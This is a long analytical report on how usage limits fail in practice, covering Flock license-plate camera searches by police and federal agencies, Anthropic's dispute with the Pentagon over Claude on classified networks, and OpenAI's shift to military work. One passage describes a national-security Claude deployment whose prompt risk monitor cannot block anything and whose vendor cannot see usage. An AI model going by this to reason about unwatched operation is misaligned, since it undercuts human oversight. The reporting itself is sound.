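On 9 May 2025 a sheriff's sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Logs obtained by EFF show that he first searched a week of records from 17,684 cameras, then widened the search to a month of records from 83,345. Some of those cameras were in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal.

In 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide*, the sheriff explained the search by saying that the woman's family feared for her safety. Flock repeated this and called other accounts "clickbait". But EFF later obtained a sworn statement in which the lead detective described a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman had taken the pills more than two weeks before her partner called the police. Deputies asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge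 her, and were told that Texas law did not allow it.

The sergeant wrote in a separate report that colleagues had mentioned a lot of blood and that he had worried the partner had hurt her. He may have been sincere, but he wrote this almost a month later, after the case had become a national scandal. The detective, who was at the scene, mentioned no blood.

The case prompted Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, to open an inquiry. He said that this search and hundreds of others had violated Illinois law (NPR Illinois, *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*, 2025). Flock's software had required agencies to formally acknowledge the Illinois rules since June 2024, but this evidently did not stop the searches.

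### The federal pilots

In August 2025 Giannoulias announced that his audit had found Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal agency that includes the Border Patrol, searching Illinois cameras directly. He called this a clear violation of state law, but whether a search breaks that law depends on what the data is for. An Associated Press report in Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025) noted that he did not say CBP had been looking for immigration information. Flock's side replied in the Illinois Times that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking.

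CBP had gained access through a trial that Flock ran from 9 May to 24 August 2025. According to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, data from three police departments showed CBP regularly searching more than 80,000 cameras. One department said it had not understood that it was sharing data with CBP. On 25 August, Flock's chief executive admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had failed to create "distinct permissions and protocols" for federal users. By then Flock had paused all its federal pilots.

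Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) answers with an unqualified no, but it also lists a spring 2025 pilot with Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE. That division made nearly two hundred searches, according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden described in 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*. Wyden wrote that the Secret Service also had access, although Flock's list of pilots does not include it.

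Langley said the pilots were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. UWCHR found a wider range of reasons for searches when it examined records from more than 30 police agencies in Washington state. Border Patrol users entered "narcotics trafficking" and "money laundering", but also "immigration", "targeting" and "investigation". At least eight agencies had chosen to share their camera data directly with the Border Patrol, which also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had never explicitly authorised it to do so.

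UWCHR could not establish how that happened. The ten departments may have turned on national sharing without realising that it gave federal agents access, or Flock may have given the agents access in another way. Flock Safety says in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* that every customer has complete control over its sharing. But a town cannot use that control effectively if it cannot tell who gets access under a setting, and by Langley's own account the software did not treat federal users separately.

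### Widening without a new contract

The towns' cameras began to serve immigration enforcement without the towns signing anything new and without any change in what the cameras photographed. The purpose widened because one customer could search another's records. This differs from gradual function creep inside a single agency, since a town's own police might never run an immigration search while other customers ran hundreds of them on the town's records.

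The federal pilots involved a new arrangement, but only between Flock and the federal agencies. Searches by local police required no new arrangement. A town that shares its data chooses who may search it, but the officer who runs the search decides its purpose. Limits in the town's policy or its state's law do not automatically bind that officer. The Texas sergeant may have broken no Texas rule, even if Illinois was right that the sharing broke Illinois law.

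Agencies can also widen the purpose on their own. EFF found that the police of Buford City Schools in Georgia ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of all their searches, and the school system openly defended the practice.

### Blocks by state and by type of agency

Flock's firmest controls restrict what an agency's account can search or share. In March 2025 it switched off national searches for Californian agencies, and in July it ended all sharing between Virginia's agencies and other states because of a new Virginia law. In August it gave federal agencies a separate label, removed them from statewide and national searches, and limited them to one-to-one sharing, which a customer must agree to. Since January 2026 a police administrator has been able to turn off all federal sharing with one switch.

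These blocks depend on which state an account belongs to and whether it is federal, both of which Flock can check without trusting the officer. But Flock cannot tell whom the officer is working for. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported that, after the reforms, ICE was still getting results through Florida's wildlife officers, whose usual work is conservation and boating. Giaritelli's *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (2026) reports that police in more than 2,300 departments assist ICE, which can include sharing Flock data.

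San Francisco's figures suggest that blocking out-of-state access might greatly reduce improper searches. The city's police let out-of-state agencies search its data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025, although California law forbids this. Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros (2026), in *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*, reported that a later police audit found 299 improper searches over a year, some of them by federal agencies. The drop is large, although the two figures may not count the same thing. Flock did not finish revoking out-of-state access to California data until November 2025, so some of the 299 searches may have happened before the block was complete. The police chief said that immigration agencies had not searched the data directly.

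### Filters on the typed reason

In June 2025 Flock began blocking searches whose stated reason contained words linked to immigration or reproductive health. It started with agencies in Illinois and Colorado, added other states over the summer, and in November let any agency in the country turn the filters on. Since December 2025 officers have also had to choose a type of offence from a standard list when they search.

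The filter works only if officers give the true reason for a search. An officer who types "ICE" gets no result, but can try again with "investigation". In the Texas case, the filter would probably have caught the word "abortion", but probably not "death investigation", which was how the sheriff's office itself described the case.

An EFF analysis of search logs found that officers had entered jokes and gibberish in the box for stating a search's reason. For one search of 19,000 cameras in 1,558 cities, the stated reason was "LMAO" (Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026)). The headline of Collins (2026), *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'*, quotes a different entry. The software accepted what these officers wrote, though they were not necessarily hiding anything.

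Some immigration work also bypasses the box where officers enter a reason for a search. The FBI distributes lists of wanted plates, and a police force can choose which lists its cameras check. Only ICE can add plates to the list called "Immigration Violator". When a car on that list passes a camera, the local force gets an alert and may call ICE. This involves no search, so officers don't enter a reason that could be filtered. EFF found this list switched on at the Sparks Police Department, whose public web page names immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

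### Audit logs

Every search leaves a record of who made it, when, for which plate and for what stated reason. A customer can get a monthly report on its own officers' searches and another on outsiders' searches of its cameras. These logs belong to public bodies, so residents and journalists can request them, whereas Microsoft's privacy promises helped hide what Unit 8200 stored. Nearly everything known about the searches for ICE comes from such requests.

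A search log is useful only if somebody reads it. When UWCHR asked the city of Sedro-Woolley for its reports, the city said it had never run any. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a campaign site that opposes the cameras, describes a South Carolina town that has civilian audits and software that looks for odd patterns. Neither covers the thousands of outside agencies that search the town's cameras. The town can see what an officer in another state typed, but not the case file that would show whether the entry was true.

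Logs have worked best for catching officers who run searches for personal reasons. Savannah's police department fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit function exposed improper searches, some for friends and family. The Institute for Justice's *Database of ALPR abuse* (2026) lists 197 incidents of misuse. Forty searches for the same former partner would stand out in a log, but a routine search for ICE is hard to spot unless the officer records its purpose.

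The filters can also make the logs less informative. Reporters found the immigration searches because officers had labelled them that way. Once the software rejects the word "immigration", an officer who wants a result has a reason to leave it out. In December 2025 Flock also reduced what the public can read by masking sensitive fields in the reports on outside searches, so that records requests would not expose active investigations or put officers at risk.

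### The changes due in January 2027

In August 2026 Flock announced that it would make several optional controls compulsory by 1 January. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that software will lock out users with abnormal search patterns until their department has reviewed them. Officers will need a case code from their records system to search. Customers will be able to choose the offences for which outsiders may search their data, and Flock will cut the standard period for keeping data from 30 days to seven.

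A case number is harder to invent than a reason, but both Texas searches had a genuine one. Towns will have some control over what searches are for by choosing which offences to permit, although the officer searching from elsewhere still selects the offence. The lockout relies on the officer's own department to decide whether the search was improper, and that department may have approved of it.

Shorter retention is the strongest of these measures because it does not depend on anyone's honesty. If every camera had kept only seven days of records, the Texas sergeant could not have searched a month of them. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) calls it the most consequential of the reforms but notes that the seven-day period is only an optional default.

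### State laws and cancellations

California bans sharing plate data outside the state for any purpose, so an auditor can find a violation from the log alone. Under the Illinois law, the auditor also has to know why somebody searched. That law contains no specific penalties, according to Capitol Wolf's *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*. California's law on unauthorised searches, meanwhile, does not cover plate data. This is partly why a San Jose police officer faced no charges after looking up a woman for a cousin whom she had accused of domestic violence, although the force fired the officer (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*).

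Newer rules tend to limit the data. Missouri's governor ordered police in September 2026 to delete records within 30 days unless an active investigation needs them, and to audit searches monthly. Wyoming legislators have considered letting police keep records for only three minutes. Contracts can also include state rules. In Connecticut, Flock may not share plate data for immigration enforcement, according to *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (Braga, 2026). Such a clause binds Flock, but not a local officer who passes on a search result.

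Courts may eventually impose stricter limits. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, is challenging the camera programmes of Norfolk and San Jose in federal court. One of its lawyers, Robert Frommer, argues that searches should require a warrant from a judge.

Many towns have left Flock instead of waiting for better limits. The campaign group Secure Justice counted more than 90 cities and counties that ended Flock contracts in August 2026 alone, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. Leaving Flock does not always end the risk, because a city may move to a competitor, as Denver did to Axon. The second time Giannoulias found that CBP was getting Illinois plate data, it came from the Forest Park police, who used a Motorola Solutions system.

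### Who should set the rules

Flock says its customers should set the limits. "It is a local decision," Langley said of data sharing in June 2025. "Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." He argued that elected officials, not a private technology company, should set the terms of policing. His worry is reasonable. In Kherson, Elon Musk decided where an army could communicate, though nobody had elected him to do so.

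The cameras have also had successes. Police used them in the search for the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University, and Flock says its technology has helped to reunite more than 2,000 missing people with their families. In *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards*, Langley (2026) defends cooperation with federal agencies by arguing that violent offenders "do not respect jurisdictional boundaries". Missouri's governor called the cameras an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool" even as he restricted them. But Flock's figure for missing people does not separate the contribution of a town's own cameras from that of national sharing, which is how the data reached ICE.

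Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank, expects police departments' own policies, more than Flock, to balance privacy and crime-fighting. Those policies could work for a department's own officers, but they do much less for a town whose records are open to thousands of other departments, each with its own policy. A local decision in Texas, for example, was enough to search cameras in Illinois.

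## Claude on US classified networks

Anthropic can't see what the US military types into Claude, whereas Flock could read officers' searches. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under contracts that limited how they could use it. By early 2026, Anthropic was trying to keep the last two limits, while the government wanted none. The dispute ended with the government excluding Anthropic from defence work as a security risk.

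### The usage policy and its exceptions

Anthropic announced its exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis in June 2024 but kept its ban on malicious cyber operations. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on Amazon's cloud for classified work. The agencies would use it through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a product for building software around language models.

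The exceptions then grew. The fullest public account of them is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Department of Defense. By January 2026 the policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and "offensive cyber operations". This permission looks much wider than the one Anthropic had announced in 2024, although a lawyer could argue that an authorised cyberattack was never "malicious".

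The bans on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare" remained throughout. The full text of the department's version is not public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had also lifted other bans, such as its public policy's ban on building targeting software.

### The agreements of July 2025

In July 2025, the department signed its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Official announcements said little about the work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

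The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included "warfighting", automated decisions, military intelligence and logistics. All four agreements also referred to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The companies must have known when they signed that the department wanted the models for more than office work.

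However, a list of aims does not cancel a ban. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because firms that now draw red lines around autonomous weapons had earlier agreed to work on "autonomous systems". But autonomous systems also include driverless supply trucks, and a company could help build one while still refusing to let its model fire a missile.

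The agreements also let the department brief the companies on its "operational missions and threats" so that they could adapt their models to military problems. The department would choose what to share in these briefings, and a vendor would not learn from them what an officer had asked the model on a given occasion.

Later versions of the contracts added items for the department to buy. The government blacked out the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so it is unclear from the papers whether they were new kinds of use or more of the existing ones.

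### What Anthropic could see

The companies that supplied Claude to the department as part of their own products agreed to Anthropic's policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If an officer had broken one of those terms, Anthropic would presumably have had to raise the matter with the contractor first.

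Anthropic was unlikely to find out how Claude was being used on these networks. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" and recorded as undisputed that Anthropic's part in these deployments ends when it hands over the model. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The version for national-security customers includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

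Anthropic could not see how its model was used because the model ran in someone else's product on someone else's servers. Secrecy alone does not explain this, since Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which the department granted after 18 months of vetting. Microsoft had at least kept bills and emails that showed roughly what Unit 8200 was storing.

An integrator also makes it harder to tell what the model contributes. People at Palantir say that language models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of a custom application (Albergotti, 2026, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*). The rest is Palantir's own software. An officer who reads a summary on a Palantir screen may not know which company's model wrote it, and Anthropic doesn't know that the officer requested it.

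### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. According to Albergotti, Claude was on the screens of officials who were monitoring the raid. He judged that Claude had played no meaningful part, because the technology was not yet good enough. Neither account explains what anyone asked Claude to do.

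A conversation between Anthropic and Palantir afterwards caused more trouble than the use of Claude itself. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was involved, "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove". According to Albergotti, the exchange took place at a regular check-in. The Palantir executive was alarmed and reported it to the Pentagon.

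Anthropic called this account false and said it had discussed only "strictly technical matters" with its partners. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic later suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Anthropic itself gave the court news reports that said the company had raised concerns with Palantir.

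Neither side claims that the raid broke a limit. Michael wrote that the use was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service". Neither side disputes that, before the government took any action against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department he had no objection.

The department objected to the question. Michael wrote that it had raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Asking the integrator is one of the few ways a vendor that can't see prompts can learn how a customer uses its model. Palantir passed the question on to the department, which later cited it as a reason to exclude the vendor, so other vendors may well conclude that it is safer not to ask.

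### The two limits Anthropic kept

The contract talks had begun before the raid. In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include similar wording in every contract for AI services.

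Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without a human decision, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Any manufacturer might make the reliability argument. Albergotti compares it to a fighter jet maker warning that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but adds that the maker wouldn't demand a promise that no pilot will exceed it. The surveillance argument is a view about what the law ought to forbid. Military officials told him that suppliers should not dictate how the Pentagon uses technology in an operation.

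Anthropic offered some flexibility. Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 its leaders had proposed exceptions to their red lines, but the department would have to call the company in real time to use them. In his memorandum on the risk, he recast this offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, the department had good reason to reject the offer, because a commander under attack can hardly be expected to call a software company.

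The department also complained that the bans were vague. A senior official told Axios that both bans left considerable grey area and that negotiating over individual uses was unworkable. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's terms unsuitable.

Albergotti writes that Anthropic had already refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because the tasks included surveillance of US citizens, and that the refusals became public in September 2025. The contractors had asked for an exception, so Anthropic did not need to detect prohibited use.

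### The threats and the designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. According to a description the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and keep it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Calling Anthropic a danger to national security is hard to reconcile with treating its products as essential to it.

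Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He also ordered the company to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

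Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The department then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By April, news reports cited by the court said that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. The reported deployment makes it difficult to believe that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic.

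The Defense Department took longer than planned to remove Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the migration was nearly ready. The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, about a month after its own deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. One of those systems was the Maven Smart System.

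### Claude in the war with Iran

During the six months of continued supply, the United States was at war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's model in the bombing, including for "target identification". Continued use did not violate Hegseth's order, which provided for a transition, although The Intercept, relaying the report, writes that it happened despite his ban.

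"Target identification" could mean, for example, that an officer asked Claude to summarise reports about a building, or to pick the ten most important buildings from a list of hundreds. The model's influence on the strike would be very different in these two cases. The term probably did not refer to finding objects in images, which other software does in the Maven Smart System.

Anthropic says it cannot know how the military uses its tools. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used them in the strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Because of that limit, the company also cannot confirm or deny the Journal's report from its own records. Anthropic did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

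### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's determination relied on two laws, and each has its own route through the courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which applies to the department's national-security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
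| What that person might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September 2026, against Anthropic by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing before acting, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a hidden way into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its argument that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that section 3252 did not let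 it ban every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case proceeded, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

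In September the same court also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints that part of the ruling. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, but the department still hired it and tried to expand the relationship. The department acted only after Anthropic refused "a contract term the Department deemed essential", so the judges concluded that the refusal, not the company's opinions, had caused the exclusion.

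Their timeline is persuasive about what set off the dispute, but it explains less well why the response went so far beyond ending a contract. Hegseth's announcement supports either reading, since he demanded access for "every LAWFUL purpose" but also accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling". Lin was considering the wider ban on Anthropic's business, while the appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

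The two decisions can both stand. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower wording of section 3252. Anthropic still lost in practice, because the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force.

### How influence over a model became a risk

The appeals court's reasoning starts with the ordinary meaning of words, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why.

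Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch. The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Suppose the department approves a version of Claude in March and replaces it with a better one in September. If Anthropic has trained the new version to decline a task that the old one performed, the department loses that function even though nobody has broken into its network. The majority counted this possible loss as a security risk. The majority also allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining how each contractor used Claude.

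This argument has some merit. An army needs to know that a tool will work, and Elon Musk's shutdown of Starlink around Kherson shows what can happen when a supplier changes its mind during a battle. But Anthropic could not have shut off Claude the way SpaceX shut off the satellites it ran, because Claude ran on servers that Anthropic couldn't reach. The department and its cloud providers also tested every new version before approving it, so a change made in training would have had to get past those tests.

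Testing cannot cover every situation, as two of the judges had pointed out at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and that Gregory Katsas worried it remained unpredictable. The same is true of the models that replaced Claude, since every AI company shapes its model in training and none can fully predict the result. This part of the argument would therefore make every AI company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic differed from the others in having said openly which uses it would not allow.

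Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought this openness should have protected Anthropic. She read "manipulate" as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion because it appears in the same list as words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

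The ruling creates a problem for any vendor that wants its limits to hold. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy, but the court still found that the company had enough influence to justify exclusion. By the same reasoning, a vendor that could shut off its model would look more dangerous. A vendor could try to avoid this by giving up control over how its model behaves, but it would then have little besides the contract to rely on.

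### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The September ruling had treated any such error as harmless because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and failed to change his mind.

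The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing might not change the result.

### Which uses broke a limit

No publicly known use of Claude clearly broke a limit in force at the time. There is more evidence about some of these uses than others.

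Using Claude for foreign intelligence analysis was not a breach, because the exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024 allowed it. The later permission for offensive cyber operations was a renegotiation, because Anthropic wrote the broader policy and its partners agreed to it. Nobody has documented a particular cyber operation that used Claude. The July 2025 agreements belong with the contracts that were never narrow, at least in their aims, since they listed warfighting from the first version.

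An exception or the department's broader policy probably covered the use in the Maduro raid. The best evidence is that the two sides agree it was permitted, even though they were fighting over almost everything else. Each had a motive to say so, since Michael's complaint was stronger if Anthropic had questioned a permitted use, and Anthropic wanted to keep its customer. The raid shows how far the work had moved from intelligence analysis, the example Anthropic gave in 2024. Even that example may have understated the early use. According to the appeals court's April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the department began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024.

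Public evidence doesn't show whether the reported use of Claude in Iran broke Anthropic's limits. It did not breach the ban on lethal autonomous warfare if commanders made the final decisions, as Admiral Brad Cooper said they always would. But Anthropic's public policy also forbids targeting software, and it is unclear from the published record whether that rule applied to the department in March 2026. If it did, "target identification" may have been a breach. Deciding would require both the text of the department's policy and the prompts, and Anthropic has only the policy.

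There is no public report that the military used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because Anthropic, which imposed the ban, had no means of detecting a violation. The department never got Anthropic's consent to remove the ban and turned to other suppliers instead. OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline.

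## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to classified deployment

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Department of Defense's classified networks. Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules had banned military use. The company loosened that limit itself over the next two years, and usually described the new work as defensive or administrative.

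### The ban and its removal

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy told users not to harm themselves or others and still ruled out weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said that the company wanted principles easy to remember and apply. He later added that it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the department's research agency.

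OpenAI may never have enforced its old ban on military use. In 2023 the company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it, and customised versions of ChatGPT suggested that US military staff were already using the chatbot for paperwork. Paperwork might not have breached the ban, because the policy prohibited military use as an example of physically dangerous activity.

Felix declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, thought the new wording left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. OpenAI's next projects came close to that limit.

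### From cyber defence to drone defence

OpenAI's early government work was mostly in research and security. Besides the DARPA project, it worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory and supplied models to the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. According to OpenAI (2025), the laboratories used the models to speed up scientific research and "bolster national security readiness".

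In December 2024 OpenAI took on a project much closer to combat, with Anduril, an American defence technology company. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) reprints the announcement. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone attacks and improve systems that "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the partnership would help protect American military personnel.

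The stated purpose was defensive, but responding to an incoming drone often means shooting it down. The announcement also listed crewed aircraft as threats, so a response could kill a pilot. OpenAI's models were to combine data quickly and "reduce the burden on human operators", but the companies did not say who or what would decide to fire. OpenAI could argue that a model that sorts incoming data is not a weapon, much as Google had argued about labelling drone video for Maven.

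### Two descriptions of one contract

OpenAI announced its prototype agreement with the department in June 2025, before the other three companies signed theirs. It said the work would transform "administrative operations", and gave as examples health care for service members and their families, data on military purchasing, and "proactive cyber defense". All uses had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. The department said the same contract covered national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains" (quoted in Kundu, *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*). OpenAI's description did not mention warfighting, though both descriptions can be accurate.

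The department at first committed much less than the $200 million ceiling. HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, lists the award at $1,999,999 and shows that the department later extended the contract's possible end date by a year, to June 2027.

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join the department's GenAI.mil platform. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) listed office tasks, such as summarising policy documents and drafting procurement papers. But it also said the platform's safeguards would support "all lawful uses", so these tasks were only examples.

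OpenAI accepted that term after months of discussion about whether its employees would tolerate the deployment, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). The company planned to rely on the model's standard guardrails, which could still block some requests. ChatGPT also lacked clearance for top-secret work, which ruled out many military uses for the time being.

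The service, called ChatGPT Mil, opened in August. Officials from both sides told reporters that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI added that ChatGPT was a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. That reasoning applies to drones but not to headquarters, where officers choose many targets and have reliable connections.

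### What the February agreement permits

On the morning of 27 February, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI shared Anthropic's "red lines" on military use (OPB, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026). That afternoon he told staff that an agreement with the department was emerging (Goldman, 2026), and he announced it a few hours later.

The next day, OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three red lines. Its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The limits in the contract are narrower than these promises. The contract language begins with a general permission, "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow depend largely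 on rules outside the contract.

The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause doesn't either. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may mean less than control, and the department can rewrite that policy. The ban on other high-stakes decisions also covers only those that already require a human's approval.

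On surveillance, the February text forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but does not define "unconstrained". EFF asked what the word means, "and according to whom?" On an ordinary reading, the clause permits any monitoring that follows some rule, even a loose one. The department may handle private information if it complies with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. The text also bans use for domestic law enforcement, except where the law allows the military to take part.

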